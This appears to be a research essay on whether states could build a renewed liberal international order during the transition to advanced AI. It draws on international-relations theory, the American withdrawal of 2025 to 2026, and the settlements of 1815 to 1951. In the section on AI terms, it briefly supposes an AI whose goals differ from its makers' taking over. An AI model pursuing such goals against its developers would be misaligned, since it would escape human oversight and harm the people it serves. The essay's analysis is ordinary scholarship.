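# Could a renewed liberal international order be built during the transition to advanced AI?

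## What is a liberal international order, and what has become of it?

A liberal international order is an arrangement among states based on open trade, shared rules and institutions, security cooperation and limits on the use of power, with democracies at its core. The United States and its partners built the present one after the Second World War, and until about 1990 it covered only their side of the Cold War. The order spread when the Soviet Union collapsed. New members joined NATO, the Western military alliance, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) was founded in 1995. Countries in eastern Europe, east Asia and Latin America turned to democracy and joined the world economy. Talk of a crisis became common after 2016, when the United States elected Donald Trump and Britain voted to leave the European Union. Since Trump began his second term in January 2025, the US government has openly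 disowned the order it had led.

Over the same years, artificial intelligence (AI) has improved so quickly that some researchers expect it to shift wealth and military strength among states faster than any earlier technology did. This raises the question of whether states could build a renewed order during that shift, or whether the shift would take away their reasons for trying. The question is hard to understand without some idea of what the old order consisted of and how much of it still works.

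### The parts of the order

The usual starting point is the work of G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton University. In *The end of liberal international order?*, Ikenberry (2018) writes that the United States and its partners organised the postwar world around economic openness, multilateral institutions, security cooperation and solidarity among democracies. A fifth feature, restraint by powerful states, runs through his other books and belongs on the list because the other four could also describe an empire.

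Open trade means states keep tariffs low and apply common rules to one another's goods. The WTO administers those rules and hears complaints from members that think another member has broken them. Multilateral institutions are standing bodies in which states deal with each other under principles that apply to all of them, unlike one-off bargains, in which the stronger side gets whatever terms its strength allows. The United Nations (UN) is the largest. The obvious example of security cooperation is NATO, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Ikenberry also counts much looser ties, so long as they make the states involved safer. The G7 is an example of solidarity among democracies. The leaders of its seven rich member states have met since the 1970s to align their policies. It has no founding treaty and depends on its members thinking of themselves as alike.

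Restraint was always the weakest part of the order, and it is harder to identify with a particular institution. The UN Charter forbids members to use force except in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, but each of the council's five permanent members can veto any action against itself. The International Criminal Court (ICC), founded in 2002 to prosecute genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, comes closer to restraining everyone, but the United States never joined it.

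Orders with all these parts can still look very different. In Ikenberry's account, they can be regional or global, and more or less dependent on one dominant state. They can also be "thin", with a few basic rules for limited exchange, or "thick", with dense commitments to integration and shared security. He describes failure as a world of closed trading blocs, spheres of influence and imperial zones. This description is a usable test of whether the order has failed, because the world could lose many UN agencies without fitting it.

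Some writers doubt that there was ever a single liberal international order. The German Marshall Fund's *What is the Liberal International Order?* argues that loose use of the term hides tensions between the order's elements and turns Western policymakers into uncritical defenders of the status quo. Porter (2018), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, goes further and calls the idea of a single postwar liberal order ahistorical. Even Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute sympathetic to the order, acknowledges that the United States regularly insisted on a veto, a dominant voting share or a legal exemption as a condition of taking part. These criticisms seem mostly right, but a partial and hypocritical set of rules still differs from no rules, and small states noticed the difference. The criticisms do, however, rule out treating renewal as the return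 of a golden age.

### American dominance and the wider order

The liberal order is distinct from American leadership, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A leading state is the one with the most power when states make their rules. Scholars call it a hegemon when it also upholds the order by funding it, policing it and bearing some of its burdens. The United States has been this order's hegemon, but whether the order could exist without one is a separate question.

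In *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben 2026), an interview from 6 February 2026, Ikenberry distinguished a US-centred Western world from a wider rules-based order tied as much to the UN as to the United States, and said one could imagine a liberal order with no American hegemon. He then weakened that claim considerably, saying that the order has performed best since 1945 when a powerful state saw its own interest in providing public goods and underwriting the rules, and that such a sponsor "remains the ideal situation". Scholars have long disputed why a powerful state would accept limits as part of that bargain. Ikenberry thinks it sensibly trades present freedom for lasting influence, while realists such as John Mearsheimer think the rules last only as long as the power behind them.

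The economic historian Robert Skidelsky argues in *On Mark Carney and the Fate of Liberal Economies* (2026) that the liberal international order always depended on the United States to enforce it. In his view, the fiction of a world without a hegemon was useful because it disguised how dependent Europe in particular had become.

There are too few historical cases to settle whether a liberal order can run without a dominant sponsor. Britain sponsored the free-trading world of the nineteenth century and the United States the order after 1945, and no liberal order of similar reach has yet run without a sponsor. There is also no obvious replacement for the United States. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026), a July article in the *Journal of Democracy*, says in its standfirst that no other democratic power will be able to uphold a new order. Cottiero (2026), one of its four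 authors, says in *Five Questions on America's Withdrawal from International Organizations* that the European Union lacks the money and diplomatic weight to replace the United States fully, partly because its members now have to spend more on defence. The distinction between hegemony and order is sound, but it therefore has practical value only if a group of states can jointly do what a single sponsor used to do.

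### The order in 2025 and 2026

The United States broke with the order deliberately, and its officials explained why. At his Senate hearing to become secretary of state, Rubio (2025), in *SFRC Confirmation Hearing Opening Remarks*, granted that the postwar order had served Americans well for decades but objected to what came after the Cold War. He said that free trade had hollowed out American industry and that China had taken the benefits of membership while ignoring the obligations. He called the order "not just obsolete" but a weapon in the hands of America's rivals.

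In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the main American foreign-aid agency, and put tariffs on a broad range of countries with little regard for WTO rules. *Can the UN survive what comes next?* (GZERO Media, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Trump ordered the government to stop taking part in or funding 31 UN entities, in addition to moves to disengage from the World Health Organization, the Human Rights Council and UNESCO. In September Rubio told reporters at the UN that the United States would never put international order above its own interests (Watkins, 2026, *International system 'broken' and US will continue to act alone, Rubio says*).

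Rubio made his sharpest statement on 13 November, in a speech defending American sanctions meant to stifle the ICC's ability to operate (The Straits Times, *Rubio assails international court in speech to conservative legal group*, 2026). The sanctions take effect in April 2027 unless the court's supporters strike a deal first. Rubio suggested that the United States would use force against any attempt to enforce the court's rulings on Americans, and he quoted the Roman general Pompey, "Stop quoting laws to men with swords." He was plainly rejecting the idea that the strong should restrain themselves. His party had lost the midterm elections badly ten days earlier, so the speech is better evidence of this administration's views than of what American policy will be in 2029.

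Some evidence points the other way. Rubio has also said that the old institutions need to be reformed and rebuilt rather than dismantled (quoted in The Daily Signal's *Rubio Demands UN Reckoning as US Reasserts Sovereignty*), and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026) judges that the United States does not seem ready to leave the UN altogether. In *The UN Isn’t Declining. It’s Decomposing*, Patrick and Zaritsky (2026) think this selective engagement also does damage, because the US government keeps the functions it likes, such as sanctions, and lets others wither. In 2025 the Security Council passed its fewest resolutions in thirty-five years, and the United States cast two of that year's four vetoes.

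The best-known response came from an ally. In *Davos 2026*, his address to the World Economic Forum on 20 January, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney (2026) borrowed an image from the Czech dissident Václav Havel. A greengrocer under communism puts a party slogan in his window. He does not believe it, but it keeps him out of trouble, and the system lasts because every shopkeeper does the same. Carney said that countries like Canada had behaved like the greengrocer. They knew that the strongest states exempted themselves from rules when convenient and that trade rules bound some states more than others, but they kept quiet because American hegemony gave them open sea lanes, stable finance and collective security. He said this bargain no longer worked because great powers were now using tariffs, payment systems and supply chains to coerce the countries that relied on them. He called the change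 "a rupture, not a transition" and urged middle powers, meaning influential states that are not superpowers, to build coalitions issue by issue.

Canada had particular reasons to say this, since Trump had talked of controlling the country. If an order lasts because everyone acts as though it were real, as the speech argues, then a G7 leader weakens it a little further by announcing that he has stopped doing so.

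*Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues, 2026), the *Journal of Democracy* article, makes a less dramatic forecast. It predicts fragmentation into overlapping regional orders, with weakened universal institutions in the middle. It argues that the United States can still re-engage, but that the change gets harder to undo the longer it goes on, partly because other governments fill the gaps. Cottiero's example is cybercrime. Russia disliked the existing treaty, which the Council of Europe had drawn up, and in 2017 began promoting a UN one. With Chinese support it got a negotiating committee in 2019, and the General Assembly adopted a convention in December 2024. Other states added human-rights safeguards to Russia's draft, but Russia still succeeded in moving the subject to a forum where it has more influence.

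### How well institutions survive desertion

Ikenberry told Maben that the WHO and the WTO were unlikely to disappear without American support and that these bodies are "very hard to kill". If they did disappear, a renewed order would have to start from nothing. An American president can weaken NATO but needs an act of Congress to leave it, and other organisations will carry on smaller, poorer or more open to Chinese influence until a later administration returns to them.

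Research on withdrawals gives him partial support. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally lead to an organisation's death, because the average member is not critical and the remaining states may cooperate more closely once the dissenter has gone. Their earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, applied survival statistics to withdrawals between 1815 and 2014. It found that one departure could leave an organisation's lifespan unchanged, that several raised the risk of death, and that the exit of a regional hegemon could even prompt reform. Still, more than a third of the international organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005 no longer exist, and it is hard to find a precedent in that record for a global hegemon that abandons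 dozens of bodies by a single order while staying in others to block them.

An institution can also survive without working as it used to. *The Future of Global Governance and World Order* (Leeds, Mosley and colleagues, 2025) introduces fifteen essays by international-relations scholars, several of which describe institutions that persist on paper while their practice changes. UN peacekeepers now aim more at stability and respect for sovereignty than at democracy and human rights, though the rules have not formally changed. Refugee law remains in force while governments find ways to keep refugees from arriving. Other contributors are more hopeful. Two expect trade to return to a largely rules-based system, and another thinks most settled borders will stay settled. In general, rules look sturdy when many governments and firms benefit from them every day, and weak when they protect people against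 their own governments. The institutions still working in late 2026 have less money, less agreement about their purpose and no willing sponsor.

### Three terms from the debate about AI

*Advanced AI* here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including AI research. It is more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. The definition covers what a system can do, not whether it understands or feels anything. A country with such systems would depend more on its computers than on its people for skilled labour, which is why advanced AI matters to diplomats. Nobody knows how large the effect would be. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists very different possibilities. In one, bottlenecks slow progress, competitors catch up and governments adapt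 without much difficulty. In another, an AI whose goals differ from those of its makers takes over.

An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of technical progress fit into a few years or less. A developer uses AI systems to design better AI researchers, which then take over the next round of design. Because software is easy to copy, the developer can run thousands of them at once. Progress accelerates if the rounds keep getting shorter, but it slows down if experiments still need long runs on scarce computers, or if good ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers improve. Research at ten times the usual pace would cover thirty years of progress in three. By comparison, the trade talks that created the WTO lasted from 1986 to 1994. When it launched, Forethought estimated that AI research would most likely become mostly automated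 two to eight years later.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and force large enough for its holder to dominate all other states. This takes much more than being ahead. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not dominate the Soviet Union. An intelligence explosion could produce such an advantage if it turned a head start of a few months into the equivalent of many years of progress, and if the leader could convert that into weapons or industry before others caught up. Both steps are uncertain. A decisive strategic advantage matters for international order because a state that had one would not need anyone's consent. Forethought researchers have asked whether the first developer of AGI could become a de facto world government.

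### What "renewed" could mean

The most modest version of renewal is restoration, in which a later American president rejoins what Trump left and resumes the old US role. CISAC's *Don't Give Up on Global Order* defends this hope, arguing that a US-led order is flawed but better than any alternative. Ikenberry thinks there will be an opening after Trump's term, but that Congress would have to take back control over tariffs and security policy, because other governments have already seen Trump return to office and will plan for another president like him. Cottiero worries that rejoining is easier than rebuilding trust, especially after the State Department has lost the staff who did that work.

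A reformed order would keep the old institutions but change their purpose. Michael McFaul, in *The International Order Is Not Dead Yet*, thinks the order will survive only with this kind of reform. Chatham House sketches one possible version, which would give more room to regional groups and coalitions of the willing, respect sovereignty more, and do less to export democracy. Manulak (2026), in *The United Nations Was Built for a Multipolar World*, suggests that the spread of power among more states may even aid reform, by helping the UN overcome obstacles that have long kept it from providing collective security. In 2018, Ikenberry described the underlying choice for liberal states as one between a "small and thick" order, a close community of democracies as in the Cold War, and a "large and thin" one, a few global principles for dangers that threaten everybody.

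The most ambitious meaning of a renewed order is a new settlement, a set of agreements, usually made within a few years, that establishes the main rules and institutions among states. The agreements of the 1940s were a settlement of this kind. A new one could reuse the UN or the WTO, but states would have to decide questions the old rules never covered, including who may build advanced AI and what the leading AI state owes other states.

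The question is whether states could agree on a settlement during the transition to advanced AI, which may include an intelligence explosion. The settlement would have to limit what even the strongest states may do, keep trade open and democracies at its core, and still hold once everyone can see who has gained power and who has lost it. It need not cover the whole world or have the United States as its hegemon. American payments to the WHO would not be enough. Nor would a treaty between the United States and China that dealt only with AI weapons, however useful, because two rivals can agree on that and share nothing else. An agreement would also count as a failure if, for example, every government signed it in 2028 and the leading state ignored it in 2031.

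## Under what conditions have strong states bound themselves to shared rules?

A settlement has to limit the strongest state, which is also the state that could most easily manage without one. Strong states have still accepted limits on a few occasions, mostly just after great wars. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, tried to explain why by comparing the peace settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 with the end of the Cold War. Most later theorists of how states make orders start from that book or argue against it. There are too few cases to prove any theory, but they help to show what a strong state has to expect of the future, and of its partners, before it accepts limits.

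### The winner's choice

A major war destroys the old rules and redistributes power at the same time. Ikenberry compares the winner's new strength to a windfall and asks what the winner will do with it. It can dominate, using its strength to win each dispute. It can withdraw and leave other states to their disputes. Or it can exercise strategic restraint, which means building institutions that limit every state, itself included, in the hope that lasting rules will preserve its favourable position for decades.

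The winner of a war has reason to restrain itself when it expects its lead to shrink. The other powers are in ruins just after the war, but they will rebuild, and then they will not offer the same terms. A winner that dominates them gains more at first but later faces recovered states that owe it nothing, whereas one that agrees early to rules they accept may still benefit from those rules when it is weaker. Domination also takes money and lives, because weaker states resist.

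Weaker states sign because waiting is dangerous. If they also expect the leader to decline, they could refuse and wait for a better deal, as Ikenberry points out, but in the meantime the leader might dominate them, or it might leave and let a stronger neighbour do so. European governments worried about both in 1919, when they were trying to get the United States to promise to defend them. An institution that commits the leader to stay and limits what it may do while it is there addresses both worries.

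A strong state's promise to follow shared rules only reassures weaker states if they believe it, and Ikenberry argues that democracies have an advantage here. A democracy argues about its foreign policy in public, so its allies can see a change coming and lobby against it. Its legislature and courts also make it harder for one person to abandon a treaty. An autocrat faces fewer such obstacles. Ikenberry's example is Tsar Alexander I of Russia, whose highly personal and eccentric foreign policy made it hard to rely on Russian commitments after 1815.

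The last step concerns what happens after the signing. Ikenberry thinks international institutions are "stickier" than many scholars' accounts imply, because other arrangements grow up around them. A carmaker, for example, builds factories in three countries because a treaty keeps tariffs low, and an army buys radios that work with its allies' radios. After twenty years, leaving is far more disruptive than it would have been in the first year. Many scholars instead treat institutions as contracts that help states share information and catch cheats, which implies that states will drop an institution once it stops being useful.

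Where shared rules do bind strong states, an order begins to resemble a constitution. A party that loses an election in a stable democracy accepts the result because the winner cannot use office to make the loss permanent. Ikenberry argues that institutions among states can also "limit the returns to power", at least to some degree. He calls his model an ideal type that none of the historical settlements fully matches.

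He expects the strategy to depend mainly on how far ahead the leader is and whether the states involved are democracies. A large lead helps because the leader is better able to give up some short-term gains and other states are more anxious to restrain it.

### What decline does to the bargain

Invented numbers (not Ikenberry's) can illustrate the trade. A leader and a follower divide gains worth 1.0 in each of two periods, now and later. Without a deal, the leader is strong enough to take 0.7 now but only 0.4 later, and the follower gets the rest. Each side also loses 0.1 per period to conflict. With a deal, they split the gains evenly and have no conflict.

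| | Leader, no deal | Leader, even split | Follower, no deal | Follower, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Later | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The leader gives up 0.1 now to gain 0.2 later. The follower gets its whole benefit at the start, when it is weakest.

Because the leader gives something up first, it has to value the later period at least half as much as the present one, and a president who faces an election in two years may not. It also has to think the deal is at least as likely to hold as to collapse. If the follower breaks the deal in the second period, the leader ends up with 0.8, less than the 0.9 it could have had by not signing.

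The follower is tempted to break the deal later, when it would get 0.5 from either keeping the deal or breaking it and fighting over the shares. If it has grown even slightly stronger than both sides expected, it does better by leaving. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. Losing 0.05 by leaving would be enough to keep the follower in here, so Ikenberry's argument depends on his claim that institutions are sticky.

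A deal is possible whether or not the leader is declining, because peace saves the two sides a combined 0.2 per period whoever is ahead, so both always prefer some division to conflict. Decline makes the leader accept a more equal division. A leader that expected to keep taking 0.7 would net 1.2 without a deal, so it would hold out for at least 0.6 of the gains in each period. A leader whose power was rising would want even more.

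The follower's ability to inflict losses on the leader matters just as much. Even a declining leader would turn down the even split if it lost nothing to conflict, because it would get 1.1 without a deal. Weak states therefore get fair terms partly because strong states would suffer losses by coercing them.

### Four settlements compared

The table compares the four cases. The United States was the leading state in the last three, and Britain came closest to that position in 1815.

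| | 1815 | 1919 | 1945 | 1989 to 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power gap | Britain led at sea and in finance, but Russia had a larger army | The United States had the largest economy but little military presence in Europe after the war | The United States made close to half of the world's manufactured goods | The United States had a larger lead than any state in three centuries |
| Regimes | Monarchies, most with no real parliament | Democracies among the main Western victors | Democracies in the West, with the Soviet Union outside | Democracies at the core, with Russia attempting the change |
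| Exhaustion of rivals | France had lost, but the other victors kept strong armies | Germany had lost and Russia was in civil war | Allied armies occupied Germany and Japan, and the Soviet Union had suffered enormous losses | The Soviet Union broke up without a great war |
| What states signed | The Vienna treaties and an alliance with regular meetings | The Treaty of Versailles, including the League of Nations | The UN Charter, the Bretton Woods agreements on money and lending, and later NATO | No general settlement, but a treaty on German unity and the agreement that created the WTO |
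| How long it held | Regular congresses for about seven years, and peace among the great powers for nearly forty | Twenty years until general war | About eighty years, though it is now weakening | About twenty-five years before serious breakdown |

The events of 1815 only partly fit Ikenberry's account. Britain tried to use institutions to restrain the powers, and a proposal for a general guarantee of security failed. Ikenberry attributes the failure mainly to non-democratic states being unable to bind themselves. Yet the great powers stayed at peace with each other until the Crimean War of the 1850s, while the settlement of 1919, which democracies dominated, lasted about half as long. The earlier settlement probably lasted longer because the powers promised much less in 1815. They agreed to a territorial balance and to meetings, and within three years they had readmitted defeated France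 as a great power. Autocracies can apparently keep modest promises for a long time when they share an interest in doing so.

Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach in 1919. He blames its failure on President Woodrow Wilson's stubborn ideas about law and institutions, poor use of American power, missed opportunities and conflicting interests among the allies. He may well be right, but his theory has only three postwar cases, and it loses considerable support if one of them has to be explained largely by bad statesmanship. The failure also shows a difficulty with democratic promises, because the two-thirds Senate vote that makes a US treaty more believable once it has passed can also block it. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles twice, and the United States never joined the League of Nations that Wilson had designed.

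The conditions were present in 1945. The United States had a much larger lead over other states than it had in 1919 or than Britain had in 1815, western European governments badly wanted an American commitment, and most of the important states in the western half of the settlement were democracies or soon became democracies under occupation. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the UN, the Bretton Woods institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. The case seems to support the theory strongly, but Ikenberry admits that the Cold War, which began almost at once, makes it hard to say how much of the cooperation in those decades came from the institutions and how much from fear of the Soviet Union.

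The years after 1989 are therefore a better test. Realists, who explain order by the distribution of power among states, had predicted that NATO would weaken once the Soviet threat was gone, and that Germany and Japan would go back to balancing against other powers. Neither happened in the following decade, and Ikenberry counts this as strong evidence that the institutions had an independent effect. He also thinks they helped end the Cold War peacefully. In his view, Soviet leaders let a united Germany join NATO partly because the West's institutions made it less likely that Western states would take advantage of Soviet weakness. The Soviet economy was failing by then, so it is hard to know how much this reassurance mattered.

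The period also poses a problem for Ikenberry's argument that a wide power gap encourages a leading state to bind itself. The gap was the widest in three centuries, yet the United States invited other countries into the order it already had rather than negotiating an ambitious new settlement. The most likely explanation is that the old Western rules were still intact, so Western governments saw no need to write new ones. A lead in power does not seem to be enough to make a strong state bind itself to new rules unless the existing order has also broken down.

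The institutions also did not always restrain the United States once it had no equal. It invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval and over the objections of France and Germany, two of its closest allies. In *Reflections on After victory*, Ikenberry (2019) revisited his argument in light of that war and China's rise. The invasion suggests that shared rules can make a hegemon lose support and goodwill for acting alone, without stopping it when it considers that loss acceptable.

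Three of the four cases followed enormous wars, so it is unclear whether a settlement can come about without one. In *Understanding change in times of crises*, He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) note that crises and wars often drove past power shifts among leading states, and they treat the end of the Cold War as a hopeful exception. They think nuclear weapons, and military technologies that favour defence, make a peaceful shift more likely now than in earlier centuries. A monopoly on some foolproof offensive capability could change this, but they consider that unlikely in the near term because advanced technologies spread so quickly. Peace is better than war, but it removes the event that has usually made new rules possible. The one peaceful case extended an old order rather than creating a new one.

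### Does a liberal order need a single superpower?

John Mearsheimer, a realist, doubts that rules can outlast the power behind them. His fullest account of the liberal order, the 2019 article *Bound to Fail*, distinguishes international orders, which include all the great powers, from bounded orders, which a great power organises among its own followers. By this definition, the West had a bounded order during the Cold War, not a liberal international one. Its main purpose was to compete with the Soviet Union, which had a bounded order of its own.

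Mearsheimer argues that an order can be liberal and international only when a liberal democracy is the sole superpower. When there are two or more great powers, each has to worry about the others and puts security before any wish to spread democracy or open markets. A lone superpower has no such rival and is free to remake the world in its own image. The American order met this condition from about 1990.

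Mearsheimer thinks a liberal international order also destroys itself. He argues that nationalism makes people resist foreigners who try to change their government. Many workers in rich countries lose their jobs because of open trade, and they vote against it. Open trade also helps other countries grow, and China grew enough to end America's position as the only great power. He expects a thin order to remain for matters such as arms control, with two thicker bounded orders beneath it, one led by the United States and one by China.

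This disagreement is partly about definitions, because Ikenberry's definition of a liberal order allows it to be regional. In a 2021 exchange about another book, he described international order as layered, with a United Nations system open to nearly all states and a more exclusive club that the democracies built alongside it during the Cold War. If that club counts as a liberal order, then one existed for four decades in a world with two superpowers, and Mearsheimer's condition is too strict.

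The rest of the dispute is about what happens when the leading state loses power. Ikenberry was right, for at least twenty-five years, to reject the realist prediction that the Western alliance would break up after 1991. But Mearsheimer was closer to the truth about where trouble would start. Ikenberry writes at length about weaker states' fear that the hegemon may leave, but he treats the hegemon's wish to keep a favourable order as fairly secure. In 2025 the United States disowned the order, in large part because American voters were angry about trade, while most of its partners wanted to keep it.

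### Rules written against a rival

In *Orders of Exclusion* (2020), the political scientist Kyle Lascurettes offers a harsher account of why strong states write rules. He argues that dominant states change the basic rules only when they see a major new threat coming, and that they write the new rules to weaken whoever poses it. If the threat is military, they concentrate on rules about behaviour, such as a ban on conquest. If it is also ideological, they add rules about who may be a member. Shifrinson, Ashford and colleagues (2021) discuss the book with Lascurettes in *Roundtable XII-12*, and the reviewers include Ikenberry, whose work the book mainly argues against.

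Lascurettes tests this on nine cases over four centuries. The victors of the Thirty Years' War wrote rules of sovereign statehood that undercut the universal claims of the Pope and the Holy Roman Empire. The powers of 1815 protected conservative monarchies against revolution. Lascurettes reads much of Wilson's plan for the League of Nations as a response to the Bolshevik revolution. After 1945, Roosevelt's successors turned away from his inclusive plans and built a Western order aimed at the Soviet Union. Lascurettes also looks at moments when a leading state could have changed the rules but chose not to, such as 1848, 1856 and 1989, and finds that the state saw little threat each time. This is an advantage over *After Victory*, which mostly studies attempted settlements.

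The theory can explain both cases that give Ikenberry trouble. In 1989 the United States had lost its only serious rival, so it had no reason to write new rules. In 1919 Wilson worried most about Bolshevism, while his Republican opponents in the Senate worried more about Germany. According to Lascurettes, the treaty failed because they feared different enemies and therefore wanted different orders.

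Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, admires the book but thinks it explains too much. Perceptions of threat are so vague that almost any change in the rules can be read as evidence that the leader saw a threat, and almost any lack of change as evidence that it did not. Gunitsky also doubts that officials were always so deliberate. Dean Acheson, one of the main American architects of the postwar order, recalled in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had groped for interpretations and sometimes reversed course. Lascurettes answers that every general theory in international relations has to simplify messy events, and that he acknowledges where his own fits badly.

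Ikenberry replies that the leader in *After Victory* uses institutions to preserve its dominance, and is not blindly seeking consensus. He argues that a club of democracies excludes other states by definition, so after 1945 the same policy bound democracies together and kept illiberal states out. He adds that Roosevelt's officials, who had studied the failures of the 1919 settlement, mainly wanted to avoid another Great Depression and another collapse of democracy, a motive Lascurettes gives less weight. He also asks why other states would not unite against a leader that had shown itself so hungry for power. Lascurettes accepts that every order mixes inclusion and exclusion, but he still thinks the leader focuses mostly on the enemy outside.

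The dates suggest that both explanations are partly right. The United States negotiated the Bretton Woods agreements and the UN Charter while the Soviet Union was still its ally, and Soviet delegates took part in both, so it is hard to explain those institutions as measures against Moscow. NATO came in 1949, when the rivalry was plain, and it committed the United States to far more than the UN did. The memory of disaster seems to have produced broad rules, and the threat of a rival then produced deeper commitments. If this is right, it will be hard to build a settlement that both includes every great power and demands much of its members.

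### Shocks, democratic waves and reversals

Ikenberry's theory depends on democracies but mostly takes their existence as given. Gunitsky explains where many of them came from in *Aftershocks* (2017), arguing that sudden rises and falls among the great powers spread the winner's form of government to other countries. Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*, describe the three ways this happens. The rising power may impose its system by force, as the Soviet Union did in eastern Europe in the late 1940s. It may promote its system with money, as the United States did with Marshall Plan aid to western Europe. Or other countries may copy a system that seems to be winning, as much of Europe did after the First World War.

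The pattern also holds for other kinds of regime. Fascism gained admirers in the 1930s because Germany seemed to recover from the Depression while the United States stagnated. In *From Shocks to Waves*, Gunitsky (2014) reports strong statistical evidence that abrupt shifts in power shaped the twentieth-century waves of democracy, fascism and communism, independently of conditions inside each country and of imitation between neighbours.

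Many of the democratic gains that follow major shocks do not last. After the First World War, more than a dozen new European states adopted parliaments, civil liberties and universal suffrage. In *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring*, Gunitsky (2014) classes that wave as completely reversed. The waves after the Second World War and the Soviet collapse were partly reversed. Gunitsky compares the process to a stock-market bubble. The shock creates strong but temporary reasons to democratise, so even countries with weak foundations for democracy join in. Then the coalition that overthrew the old regime falls apart, the surviving elites learn to manage elections, early hopes prove unrealistic, and the outside power that encouraged the change loses interest.

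Lascurettes raises the serious objection that the loss of communist governments in eastern Europe may have caused much of the decline in Soviet power, whereas Gunitsky's theory requires the decline to come first. Gunitsky measures national power with an index that includes population, steel, energy use and military personnel. On that index, the Soviet Union was still ahead of the United States in the mid-1980s, and its steepest fall came between 1990 and 1992, after those governments had begun to collapse. Gunitsky is willing to accept that Soviet reforms set off the shock, but he insists that the effect on other countries was much the same whatever the cause.

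His work complicates Ikenberry's condition about democracies. A democracy that suddenly pulls ahead of other states will likely gain many new democratic partners, which should make it easier to agree on binding rules. But these partners are the most likely to slide back within a decade or two, when the agreement has to survive a change in the balance of power. If the next sudden shift favors an autocracy, other states will probably imitate it, and the group of democracies will shrink just when its members most need it.

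Gunitsky also argues that how deeply the United States got involved after each shock depended on how constrained it was and how threatened it felt. After 1918 it had limited freedom of action in Europe and faced no great threat, so it did little. After 1945 it had more freedom and a dangerous rival, and it did a great deal. After 1989 it had even more freedom but hardly any threat, and it did not try to fundamentally rebuild institutions. Gunitsky agrees with Lascurettes that having a rival is important, but does not claim that the rival determines the content of the rules.

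Established democracies can backslide too, or at least become less reliable. Ikenberry told Maben in 2026 that polarised societies have a harder time making international commitments. When one of the two parties rejects the country's traditional role abroad, he said, allies have to assume that any promise may last only four or eight years, though party competition does no harm in itself. Ikenberry's *After Victory* treated American democracy as a source of credibility, but he now sees the state of American politics as a reason for doubt. He has also come to think that the order got into trouble when it spread across the world after the Cold War and the democracies at its centre became less cohesive.

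### The conditions

None of the rival theories shows that strategic restraint is a myth, but they do show that it is rarer and more fragile than the American success after 1945 suggests. Taken together, the cases point to six conditions that make a strong state likely to accept shared rules and keep to them:

- A sudden change puts one state, or a group that acts together, well ahead and also discredits the old rules. Great wars have done this. No peaceful change has yet led to a wholly new settlement.
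- The leader expects its advantage to shrink, and its government cares about the period after that happens.
- Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, but can still make domination expensive.
- The leader can make promises that survive a change of government, which in a democracy means support from more than one party.
- Leaving the agreement becomes costly before the balance of power shifts against it.
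- The members have a common rival or a recent disaster to hold them together. A rival tends to produce deeper commitments, but it also leaves at least one great power outside.

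## How was the settlement of the 1940s made?

Overlapping groups of states made the settlement that followed the Second World War through several agreements between 1944 and 1951. Governments began drafting it long before the war ended. The US State Department started work on a replacement for the League of Nations in 1939. The great powers had agreed on most of the UN Charter before other countries saw a draft.

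At least one proposal for an AI convention uses the UN Charter as an analogy, and van der Merwe and Hadshar, in *Research note on the UN Charter*, searched its history for lessons about governing AGI. They spent 20 hours on the research and call their conclusions tentative. Most of their account agrees with fuller histories, but two of their claims about vetoes look wrong, and both affect the lessons to be drawn from the period.

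| Date | Agreement | Who took part | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1944 | Bretton Woods agreements | 44 countries | The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, without the Soviet Union |
| June 1945 | UN Charter | 50 countries | The UN, with a veto for five states |
| 1946 | Baruch Plan for atomic energy | 12 countries on a UN commission | Failure |
| October 1947 | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade | 23 countries | "Provisional" trade rules that lasted until 1995 |
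| March 1948 | Charter of the International Trade Organization | 53 countries | Failure, because the US Congress never voted on it |
| April 1948 | Marshall Plan | The United States and western Europe | About $13 billion in aid |
| April 1949 | North Atlantic Treaty | 12 countries | NATO |
| April 1951 | Treaty of Paris | France, West Germany and four neighbours | The European Coal and Steel Community |

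### Planning before victory

Leo Pasvolsky was the official in charge of the American work, and van der Merwe and Hadshar describe him as the Charter's foremost author. He began in 1939, but the work more or less stopped when war broke out and only resumed properly in early 1942. That July, a special subcommittee on international organisation started meeting under Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state. Van der Merwe and Hadshar say it met 45 times in nine months, but the last meeting seems to have been in June 1943, which would make the period closer to a year.

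The members read the League's covenant article by article to work out why it had failed. Welles thought that one of President Wilson's greatest mistakes had been to let the First World War end without firm agreements among the allies about the peace. He also expected a government that arrived with a detailed plan to have an advantage over those with only general ideas. He was right, as the other powers mostly ended up amending an American text.

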